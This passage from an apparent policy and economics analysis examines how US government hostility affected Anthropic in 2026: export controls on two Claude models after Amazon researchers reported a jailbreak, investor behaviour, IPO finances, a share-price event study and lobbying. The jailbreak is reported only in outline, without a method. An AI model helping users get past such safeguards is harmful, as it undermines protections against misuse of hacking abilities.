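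This method would not measure how many customers the publicity attracted, because both groups saw it. Consumer card data could help estimate that. If people subscribed to Claude out of sympathy with Anthropic, sign-ups after Trump's "Radical Left" post should have risen faster in strongly Democratic areas than in Republican ones with similar earlier growth. If they rose equally in both, either the products or the publicity from the post attracted the new subscribers.

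## Regulatory orders that can take a product off the market

Private customers could ignore the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic because they could still legally buy Claude. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night, no customer anywhere could use either model, and the more widely sold one stayed offline for 18 days.

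### How an export control reaches a user inside the United States

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a US company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can publish a general rule or send one company a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, usually for particular buyers.

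If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to a colleague from India who is in Texas on a work visa, U.S. law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the same idea to AI in a letter to Anthropic, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required the company to get a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

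It is doubtful that the law extends that far. Claude's users receive answers from a model running on a distant computer and never possess the model itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that Congress had not designed these powers for publicly accessible AI systems, and that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had skipped a required process of public notice and interagency consultation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

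### Why Americans lost access too

A customer's email address and payment card don't reveal citizenship. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 programmers using Fable 5 through a single corporate account, and 60 of them are foreigners on work visas. If Anthropic leaves the account open, any request from those 60 could break the law. The bank may also have automated tools that send requests to the model on behalf of its staff, a problem the law firm Greenberg Traurig raises in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). To keep such accounts open, Anthropic would have needed every such customer to sort its employees and software by nationality that same evening. Instead, it switched the models off for everyone and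 left older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 available.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work, so a long ban could have slowed the company's research as well as its sales.

### From launch to recall

Anthropic had introduced the first Mythos model in April, saying its ability to find and exploit software flaws made it too dangerous for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, selected organizations used it to repair their own systems. Officials later approved a list of 111 more organizations, but Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 others. The Washington Post, as summarized by Herrera and Nolan, reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before the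 next launch. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection.

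Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and notified Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with the White House about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan, citing two sources familiar with Amazon, report that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies also called senior officials. Analysts quoted by Roytburg pointed out that Amazon sells models that compete with Claude, but nothing in the reported conversation suggests that Jassy asked for a ban.

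Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about what happened in between. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Officials told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Both versions could be nearly true if Amodei argued that the flaw was minor and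 the officials took this as a refusal.

Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of Veracode, said the usual remedy is to tell the developer and let it patch the flaw, and that a ban hurts defenders as well as attackers.

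On June 26, Lutnick allowed about 100 organizations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### The commitments that ended the controls

Lutnick's final letter mentions three promises, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models and address them, to help develop standards for future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. The company's own announcement is more detailed:

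- It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the relevant agencies, and let them test the new safeguards.
- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing capacity for government testing.
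- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 reject more harmless programming requests than before.

A safety-focused developer might have made these promises anyway, and Anthropic had been letting government experts test its models for almost two years. The Pentagon had wanted the company to drop restrictions, whereas the Commerce Department wanted stronger ones, so Anthropic gave in to Commerce without giving up a safety commitment. But doing so gave officials more say over future launches. When Lutnick partly lifted the controls on June 26, he reserved the right to change the license requirements "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department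 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### Whether politics explains the order

The department never published its reasons, but its officials had a serious argument. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and Fable 5 was a Mythos model behind a set of safeguards. If Amazon could get past those safeguards in two days, a hostile government might too. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a fear that China would use the model or copy it by training another model on its answers. On this argument, waiting for evidence of an attack would have meant acting too late.

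Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising the danger. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," he said, as quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. It tested other models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8 could also identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do this, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

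These are the company's own tests, though Moussouris's reading of the report supports them. They address Amazon's examples well but the government's fear less completely, because a bypass that produced routine results on easy flaws might produce more dangerous ones on hard flaws. Officials told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic denies. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center examined the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting their view accurately, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

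The best comparison is with OpenAI, a developer the government got on well with but also treated cautiously. On June 26, after talks with officials, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models only to a short list of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but did not want such reviews to become the default, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

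Officials negotiated with OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties. Timing partly explains the difference, because officials could ask OpenAI to hold back models it had not yet released. OpenAI had also just seen the government shut down its main competitor's best product, so its cooperation is not evidence of how officials would have treated a developer that argued back. By autumn, the White House Accord gave Anthropic and its main rivals the same deadlines.

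Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, couldn't tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". It seems unlikely that the order was purely a punishment. The warning came from an investor in Anthropic, the order cut off the National Security Agency's own access to Mythos, and Lutnick lifted it within three weeks, while the Pentagon's March designation stayed in place. Bad relations probably still made the response harsher. Officials who trusted Anthropic might have given it a week and a copy of the evidence before resorting to a ban. A much better test of whether they singled out Anthropic would be how they treated a rival with an equally capable model and a jailbreak discovered after launch, but GPT-5.6 was not such a case.

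### What a day offline could cost

Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion when it launched Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. That is about $129 million a day. The loss from an order depends on how much of that revenue stops, which nobody outside the company knows, so the figures below are illustrative and don't estimate what Anthropic lost in June.

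| Share of revenue that stops | Loss per day | Loss over 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 million | $116 million |
| 25% | $32 million | $580 million |
| 100% (an order covering every Claude model) | $129 million | $2.3 billion |

The June loss was probably near the first row or below it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have depended on it, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8. Subscribers had often already paid for the month. The newsletter Weiss Ratings, in *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, points out that Anthropic's published revenue figures are too far apart to isolate the effect of the suspension.

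If the same order came six months after a launch, when businesses had built the model into their products, the share would be much higher. A longer ban would also raise it, since customers would have time to move to a rival's newer model and some would not come back.

### Why this power can matter more than a contract

The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth at most $200 million, or about a day and a half of the company's total revenue in June. A developer that loses a contract can still sell to other buyers, but an export order can cut off all buyers at once, regardless of demand. Anthropic's strong position with private customers did not protect it from such an order.

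Such an order also targets the models a developer most needs to sell. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. Under that policy, a developer could keep selling its older models and may remain solvent for a long time, but it can't stay among the leading developers if it can't sell its best work. The 18-day ban was too short to test this, though a year-long ban would have been long enough.

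Courts can do little about orders that take effect this quickly. Anthropic had waited 17 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon's measures, and in June it settled with the Commerce Department in about the same time without suing. A developer losing sales every day has a strong reason to accept conditions, even if it thinks it would eventually win in court.

Any company with a sufficiently capable model could receive an order like this, whatever its politics. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that OpenAI might now think twice before releasing its next model. But a safety-focused developer is more exposed because the government can use the developer's own warnings as evidence. Objecting is also awkward for such a developer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic repeated that the government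 should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall and that the order had not come through a clear and fair process set out in law. By December, Congress had proposals for such a process but had passed none.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also said that its position on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026).

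## How political hostility affects access to capital

In the nine months after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, investors paid about $185 billion for Anthropic shares. The company had raised roughly a third of that in its first five years. Hostility from Washington didn't cut Anthropic off from capital, but it may have made the money more expensive, and a developer less attractive to investors might not have got it at all.

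### How hostility reaches an investor

Political hostility may lead an investor to expect the company to sell less. Suppose a developer would be worth $400 billion if the government left it alone, and there is a 10% chance that officials do something that halves its value. An investor who cares only about the average outcome would value it at $380 billion, or 5% less. The developer can still raise money, but it has to sell a slightly larger stake. To raise $30 billion, it would sell about 7.9% of the company instead of 7.5%.

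A small extra risk hardly affects a strong company. But a weak company may have only one serious backer, and if that backer is already unsure, the extra risk could be enough to make them withdraw.

An investor may also fear for its other holdings. A venture fund with $100 million in Anthropic might have $3 billion in companies that sell to the Pentagon. If officials make business harder for those companies, the fund could lose more than its entire Anthropic stake. Krishna Rao's secondhand report that the Pentagon had contacted companies in a major investor's portfolio describes this kind of pressure. A few such calls could make a fund manager question whether the next investment is worth the trouble.

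Some investors refuse to fund a developer because of its politics. The best-known example is 1789 Capital, a venture firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. According to press reports, it considered investing in Anthropic in early 2026 but declined on ideological grounds, citing the company's support for AI regulation, its hiring of former Biden officials and its executives' past criticism of Trump. The firm had also invested in Elon Musk's companies, which compete with Anthropic, so ideology may not have been its only reason. Anthropic raised $30 billion that February without 1789, and even a $1 billion investment from the firm would have been only about 3% of the total.

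Axios reports that, outside biotech, venture capitalists once mostly avoided startups that dealt closely with government because they found politics and procurement too unpredictable. Many dropped that caution in the few years before the Pentagon dispute.

### Which investors can ignore the pressure

An investor's exposure to political hostility depends mainly on what else it wants from Washington. A European fund that owns no American defense companies can ignore a hostile defense secretary, and so can a wealthy individual who invested out of concern about AI risk.

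Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the government, and officials can challenge their mergers and investments. But they also earn money from Anthropic as a customer, which gives them a reason to want it to survive. Foreign state funds don't need Pentagon contracts, but their governments may need other things from the United States. For example, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX invested in Anthropic in February 2026, and the United Arab Emirates needs American licenses to import advanced chips.

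Political connections can also protect an investor. Founders Fund, whose co-founder Peter Thiel was an early Trump supporter, helped lead the round that 1789 Capital stayed out of. As an early backer of Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, it had a lot of defense business at risk, but it presumably judged that officials would not treat it as an enemy.

A stock market listing makes it harder for officials to retaliate against a developer's investors, because they can't contact thousands of anonymous shareholders. But those shareholders can sell within seconds of a hostile announcement, which a venture fund usually can't do.

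A developer's own finances matter as much as its investors do. Anthropic has positive cash flow, so it can go without new investment while investors are nervous more easily than Safe Superintelligence can.

### Funding rounds under two presidents

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2021 | $124 million | – | Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz | Biden |
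| Anthropic | April 2022 | $580 million | – | Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX group | Biden |
| Anthropic | May 2023 | $450 million | about $4 billion | Spark Capital, Google | Biden |
| Anthropic | September 2023 to March 2024 | $4 billion | – | Amazon | Biden |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 to early 2024 | $750 million | about $18 billion | Menlo Ventures | Biden |
| Anthropic | November 2024 | $4 billion | – | Amazon | Biden |
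| Anthropic | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed | Trump |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq, Fidelity, Lightspeed | Trump |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue, Founders Fund, MGX | Trump |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | about $965 billion | – | Trump |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion placed privately | about $1.5 trillion | Stock market investors | Trump |
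| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | about $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia | Biden |
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia | Trump |
| Safe Superintelligence | By August 2026 | about $4 billion more | – | Nvidia | Trump |

Anthropic's early money came from a small circle of people who worried about AI risk. One of them was FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, who was also a large donor to Democrats. His companies invested $500 million, most of the 2022 round, and went bankrupt that November. He was later convicted of fraud. The connection embarrassed Anthropic and gave critics another reason to place it in a political camp. But the company raised $450 million six months after the collapse, and in 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's creditors.

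Anthropic raised far more under Trump than under Biden, but this is little evidence of either president's effect, because investors were putting much more into every leading AI company by 2025. Safe Superintelligence's valuation rose more than sixfold in the seven months spanning the change of administration, although it had no product. Investors evidently didn't mind a safety brand in itself. But the company had no public quarrel with the government, so its case doesn't show how investors would have reacted if officials had become hostile to it.

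The February and May rounds are more informative because the Pentagon's designation came between them. The February round closed about two weeks before Trump's order, after months of White House criticism of Anthropic. By May the company had received the designation, won a court injunction against most of the government's measures, and still had an unresolved case in Washington. If the $965 billion valuation in May includes the new money, as is usual, investors valued the existing business at about $900 billion, or 2.4 times the company's value after the February round. OpenAI, which had taken over the Pentagon work, was valued at $852 billion at the end of March.

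Sales growth explains most of that increase. Mowshowitz reports that revenue grew 45% in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Revenue for the first half was $16.3 billion, so the company must have taken in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter. Quarterly revenue therefore grew about two and a half times from the first quarter to the second, roughly as much as the valuation did.

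Investors valued the company at roughly 27 times its annualized revenue in February, 21 times in May and 22 times in November, using revenue figures from about the same dates. The drop after February could reflect a political discount. But investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company gets bigger, because it can't keep doubling, and that would explain the drop equally well.

The timing of Anthropic's fundraising also helped. By the start of March, it had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in February, according to Axios. It therefore didn't have to raise money during the weeks when Hegseth's order to contractors threatened its supply of chips. A developer two months from running out of cash would have had to raise money in March, on whatever terms it could get, or settle with the Pentagon.

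### How investors split in March 2026

For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) spoke to six Anthropic investors. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but thought it should be realistic about rival countries that accepted fewer constraints. He was also disappointed that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about national security in public.

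Others supported the company. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital published an essay in Italian that described Amodei as a kind of champion of AI ethics. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the business: "Contracts lost but millions of supporters won." He added that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help.

Russell criticized how Anthropic handled the dispute but expected no real financial damage because it was "really just one contract". His view of the contract was reasonable, but he left out the threat to Anthropic's sales to the Pentagon's other suppliers.

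Six people can't represent roughly 270 owners, and those willing to talk may have had stronger opinions than the rest. One of them, who had met Amodei during fundraising in 2023, asked for anonymity because they feared for their own business. Mathews also notes that Anthropic had a strong base in Europe and many early investors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Both groups were likely to sympathize with its position. A developer with more typical owners might have faced more pressure to give in.

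The largest investors were more careful. Semafor reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Jassy also met Amodei around that time. Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution. None of this shows that anyone threatened to withdraw money, but the investors most likely to sell or stay away had little reason to tell a reporter.

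Investors who want a settlement have less formal power now that Anthropic is a listed company. According to its S-1, Class N shares, which mainly belong to strategic business partners, carry no votes except where the law requires them. The founders can also outvote everyone else on general matters, so a worried partner can't vote the management out. It can still refuse to invest again or, if it is also a cloud provider, provide less computing capacity.

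### Political risk in the S-1

Anthropic warned buyers of its shares about politics at some length. It wrote that its public positions, policy advocacy and executives' statements had attracted "criticism from influential political figures" and might continue to do so. Stanciuc lists what the company thought could follow:

- investigations
- rules that officials apply to Anthropic but not to similar rivals
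- worse treatment in government contracts
- unfavorable visa decisions for its staff

Anthropic did not name Trump or his administration, though Trump had mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" in September. It also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and said that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw antitrust scrutiny. Because three of those companies have invested in Anthropic, an antitrust case could affect its funding directly, by blocking investments rather than frightening investors.

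The company told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to keep doing both.

The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 are weak evidence of how likely the risks are. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a risk that later comes true, so its lawyers include every risk they can think of. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk section takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. But several of the political warnings describe events that had already happened, including the designation and the export controls. Investors who bought shares in November could check those events for themselves and could not claim to be unaware of them.

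### Why a growing company lost $104 billion

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The company lost another $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Over the nine months, it lost about $104 billion on revenue of about $33 billion.

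Most of the loss was an accounting charge, which was so large because investors had become much keener on Anthropic. Those two numbers alone are therefore not evidence that the government nearly ruined the company in the fight with the Pentagon.

Mowshowitz explains that the company had issued notes whose recorded value had to rise with its share price. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion through a note that can be exchanged for a fixed number of shares, currently worth $10 billion. If the share price triples, the investor can exchange the note for $30 billion of stock. The company then has to record a $30 billion debt and report the extra $20 billion as a loss, although it hasn't paid out any money. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears. The existing shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

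The operating result leaves out this kind of charge and is a better guide to the business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Q3 2026 Operating Loss Comes In at $567 Million* (2026) puts the operating loss at a small fraction of that quarter's net loss. The remaining $22.7 billion of the net loss probably came mostly from the same revaluation. Bloomberg had earlier reported an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would be a profit of about $1.8 billion, but adjusted figures usually leave out shares given to employees as pay.

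By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the share sale and still had $131 billion of it, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding.

Anthropic still needs investors because of its long-term computing bills, which have grown since the first version of the S-1. A November update put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. EconoTimes reports $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total.

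### The November share sale

Anthropic and participating co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18 and 19, for a total of $81.3 billion. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* that the company placed another $26 billion privately and that demand pushed the price above the expected range of $70 to $78. The banks then used their option to sell up to 147 million extra shares, taking the total to $119.5 billion.

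By then the appeals court in Washington had upheld the Pentagon's designation and Anthropic had warned that export controls might return. Investors still paid more than the company had first asked for. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which need good relations with federal regulators, agreed to be named on the offering.

The strong demand doesn't show what the price would have been without the hostility. If political risk lowered the price by 5%, the shares would otherwise have sold for about $87.40, and the sale would have raised $4.3 billion more, over 20 times the most that Anthropic could have earned from its Pentagon contract. The dispute's largest financial cost could therefore be a discount that nobody can observe. A discount of that size would still not have threatened a company that had just raised more than $100 billion.

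Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, closed at $97.17 and kept falling. On November 24 they dropped below their $83 IPO price for the first time (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*), although analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive. Three days later the shares rose 10.98%, their best day since the listing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*).

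Politics did affect AI shares that month, though the pressure came partly from Trump's opponents. Democrats had swept the midterm elections, and some of the winners at federal and state level wanted to slow data center construction. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, report that the results added to fears of an AI bubble. Anthropic needs enormous numbers of data centers, so a Democratic government could hurt it too, even if it weren't hostile to the company.

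### What one day of falling prices can prove

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum had justified the designation, spoke publicly about Anthropic on November 20, the stock's second day of trading. The shares fell 9.1% that day. The standard way to test whether the two are connected is an event study, which compares a share price's movement around an event with what would be expected from the overall market's movement.

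A researcher first looks at the months before the event to see how the stock usually moves when the whole market rises or falls. This gives a prediction for the day in question:

expected return = a + b × market return

Here *a* is the stock's average daily drift, and *b* is how strongly it responds to the market. The "abnormal return" is the actual return minus the expected return, which leaves the part that the market doesn't explain. The researcher then checks whether it is large compared with the stock's ordinary daily movements.

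Anthropic had one day of trading history, so nobody could estimate *a* or *b*. The simplest substitute is to assume that the stock should have matched a benchmark exactly, but the answer then depends on the benchmark. The table uses closing figures from Troise and Veiga for Anthropic and the two broad indexes, and from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) for the rest. CoreWeave rents out computing capacity for AI.

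| Benchmark | Change on November 20 | Anthropic's abnormal return (points) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −3.7% | −5.4 |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.3% | −3.8 |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −7.1% | −2.0 |
| CoreWeave | −12.0% | +2.9 |
| Nvidia | −14.0% | +4.9 |

Anthropic's stock fell more than the broad market that day but did rather well compared with the companies whose business is most like its own. If the stock normally moves 1.5% for every 1% move in the Nasdaq, which is plausible for a new technology company, the index's decline would account for a fall of about 8%, leaving little more than one percentage point to explain.

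The timing also makes it harder to blame Michael for the fall in Anthropic's shares, which were already down more than 10% at 7:25 that morning, before the market opened (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Unless he spoke before then, he can't have caused that drop, and the stock closed slightly above that level.

There was plenty of other news. Reuters had reported that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting, Apple was planning its own AI agent, and the banks were adding their extra Anthropic shares to the market. Big falls on a second day of trading are also fairly common. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price*, notes that Facebook and Uber each fell 11% on their second day, and that banks sometimes buy a new stock near its offering price to support it. Anthropic's low that day was $83.05, so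 such buying may have kept the price from fully reflecting what investors thought.

Suppose a researcher solved all these problems and found an abnormal return of −3.8%. If the stock's unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 4 points, a return of that size would often occur by chance. A move would have to be about 8 points in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Anthropic beat the Nasdaq by 8.7 points on November 27, so daily swings of this size do happen.

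Michael's remarks may have done harm even though the result was too small to stand out. The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the previous close, so 3.8% was about $67 billion. An official could wipe out tens of billions of dollars of value in a day, and this method wouldn't distinguish his effect from noise.

Share prices also respond only to surprises. Everyone who bought Anthropic stock in November already knew that the Pentagon disliked the company, so they learned nothing new when an official repeated it. The worst of the hostility, from February to June, came before Anthropic had a public share price to study.

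The D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic's request for a rehearing would be a much better test. Investors don't know how the court will rule, the ruling will come out at a definite moment, and researchers could compare share prices minute by minute before and after it. If Anthropic's stock jumped when the court agreed to rehear the case and similar companies' shares didn't, the size of the jump would give the first direct estimate of what the designation costs Anthropic's shareholders. But the jump would reflect only how much the ruling changed investors' expectations, since some of them will already have bet on the result.

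## Lobbying, elections and influence over AI policy

Even a well-funded developer can fall behind if it pays for safety work that its rivals skip. Governments can require rivals to do the same work, so influence over the rules can help a careful firm stay among the leading developers without dropping its commitments. Anthropic put more than $43 million into lobbying and a political group in the first seven months of 2026. By December the White House was asking every leading developer for the kind of safeguards Anthropic favored, while the Pentagon's designation of the company remained in force.

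### What a shared rule is worth

Suppose two large developers each have $2 billion a year left for training new models after paying their other bills. One of them spends $500 million of that on safety testing. A startup with $400 million in sales has $100 million left for training. The table shows what each could spend on its next model under different rules.

| Who has to pay for testing | Careful developer | Large rival | Startup |
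|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the careful developer pays by choice) | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Every developer | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | −$400 million |
| Developers with more than $500 million in sales | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $100 million |

Without a law, the rival can spend $2 billion more than the careful developer on training over four years. A law that covers both eliminates that difference, though it gives the careful developer no more money. Both can also raise prices to pay for the testing without losing customers to each other.

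An AI safety law that covers every developer can ruin startups, so a company might support it either because it wants safer AI or because it wants fewer competitors. Its public statements would sound much the same in both cases. Whether it would accept an exemption for small firms is a better clue to its motive.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, echoing the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers shared Sacks's suspicion. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

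The two best-known state laws on advanced AI exempt small firms from their main requirements. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and which has been in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

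A startup with $50 million in sales therefore has few or no duties under either law. Safe Superintelligence, which has no sales, would be exempt from the main duties even if it trained the world's most powerful model. This exemption makes the laws weaker as safety measures, but a company trying to shut out new competitors would want the laws to cover startups. The rivals that must comply include Google, Meta and OpenAI, which can afford it as easily as Anthropic can.

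The accusation still has some merit for companies just above the revenue threshold. If compliance costs $6 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $600 million in sales, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also had a published safety policy years before SB 53, so complying with a law that requires one costs it less than a firm starting from nothing. The startups Sacks was defending may also have to follow other state laws, on subjects like discrimination, that have no such threshold.

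Federal lawmakers have copied the idea of exempting smaller firms. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in the House in July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill set duties that varied with a developer's size. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), cosponsor Scott Franklin said it focused on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models.

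The thresholds are good evidence against the claim that these laws protect Anthropic from startups. They don't show whether the company would later support a costlier system, such as a licensing regime with approvals only a few firms could afford.

### What the developers spend on lobbying

Anthropic began lobbying in Washington in 2023 and spent $210,000 that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Its spending then rose every quarter until late 2025, so the growth began well before the dispute with the Pentagon. Federal disclosures show that Anthropic spent $720,000 on lobbying in 2024 and OpenAI spent $1.76 million.

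The 2025 totals for the larger companies below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The totals for the first half of 2026 come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
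|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | – |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | – |
| Alphabet | $13.1 million | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | about $5 million |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | – |
| Anthropic | less than $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | – | $2.2 million |

Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than Nvidia's $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Anthropic's spending was less than two cents for every $100 of its revenue. Meta spent far more, $5.9 million in the third quarter, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

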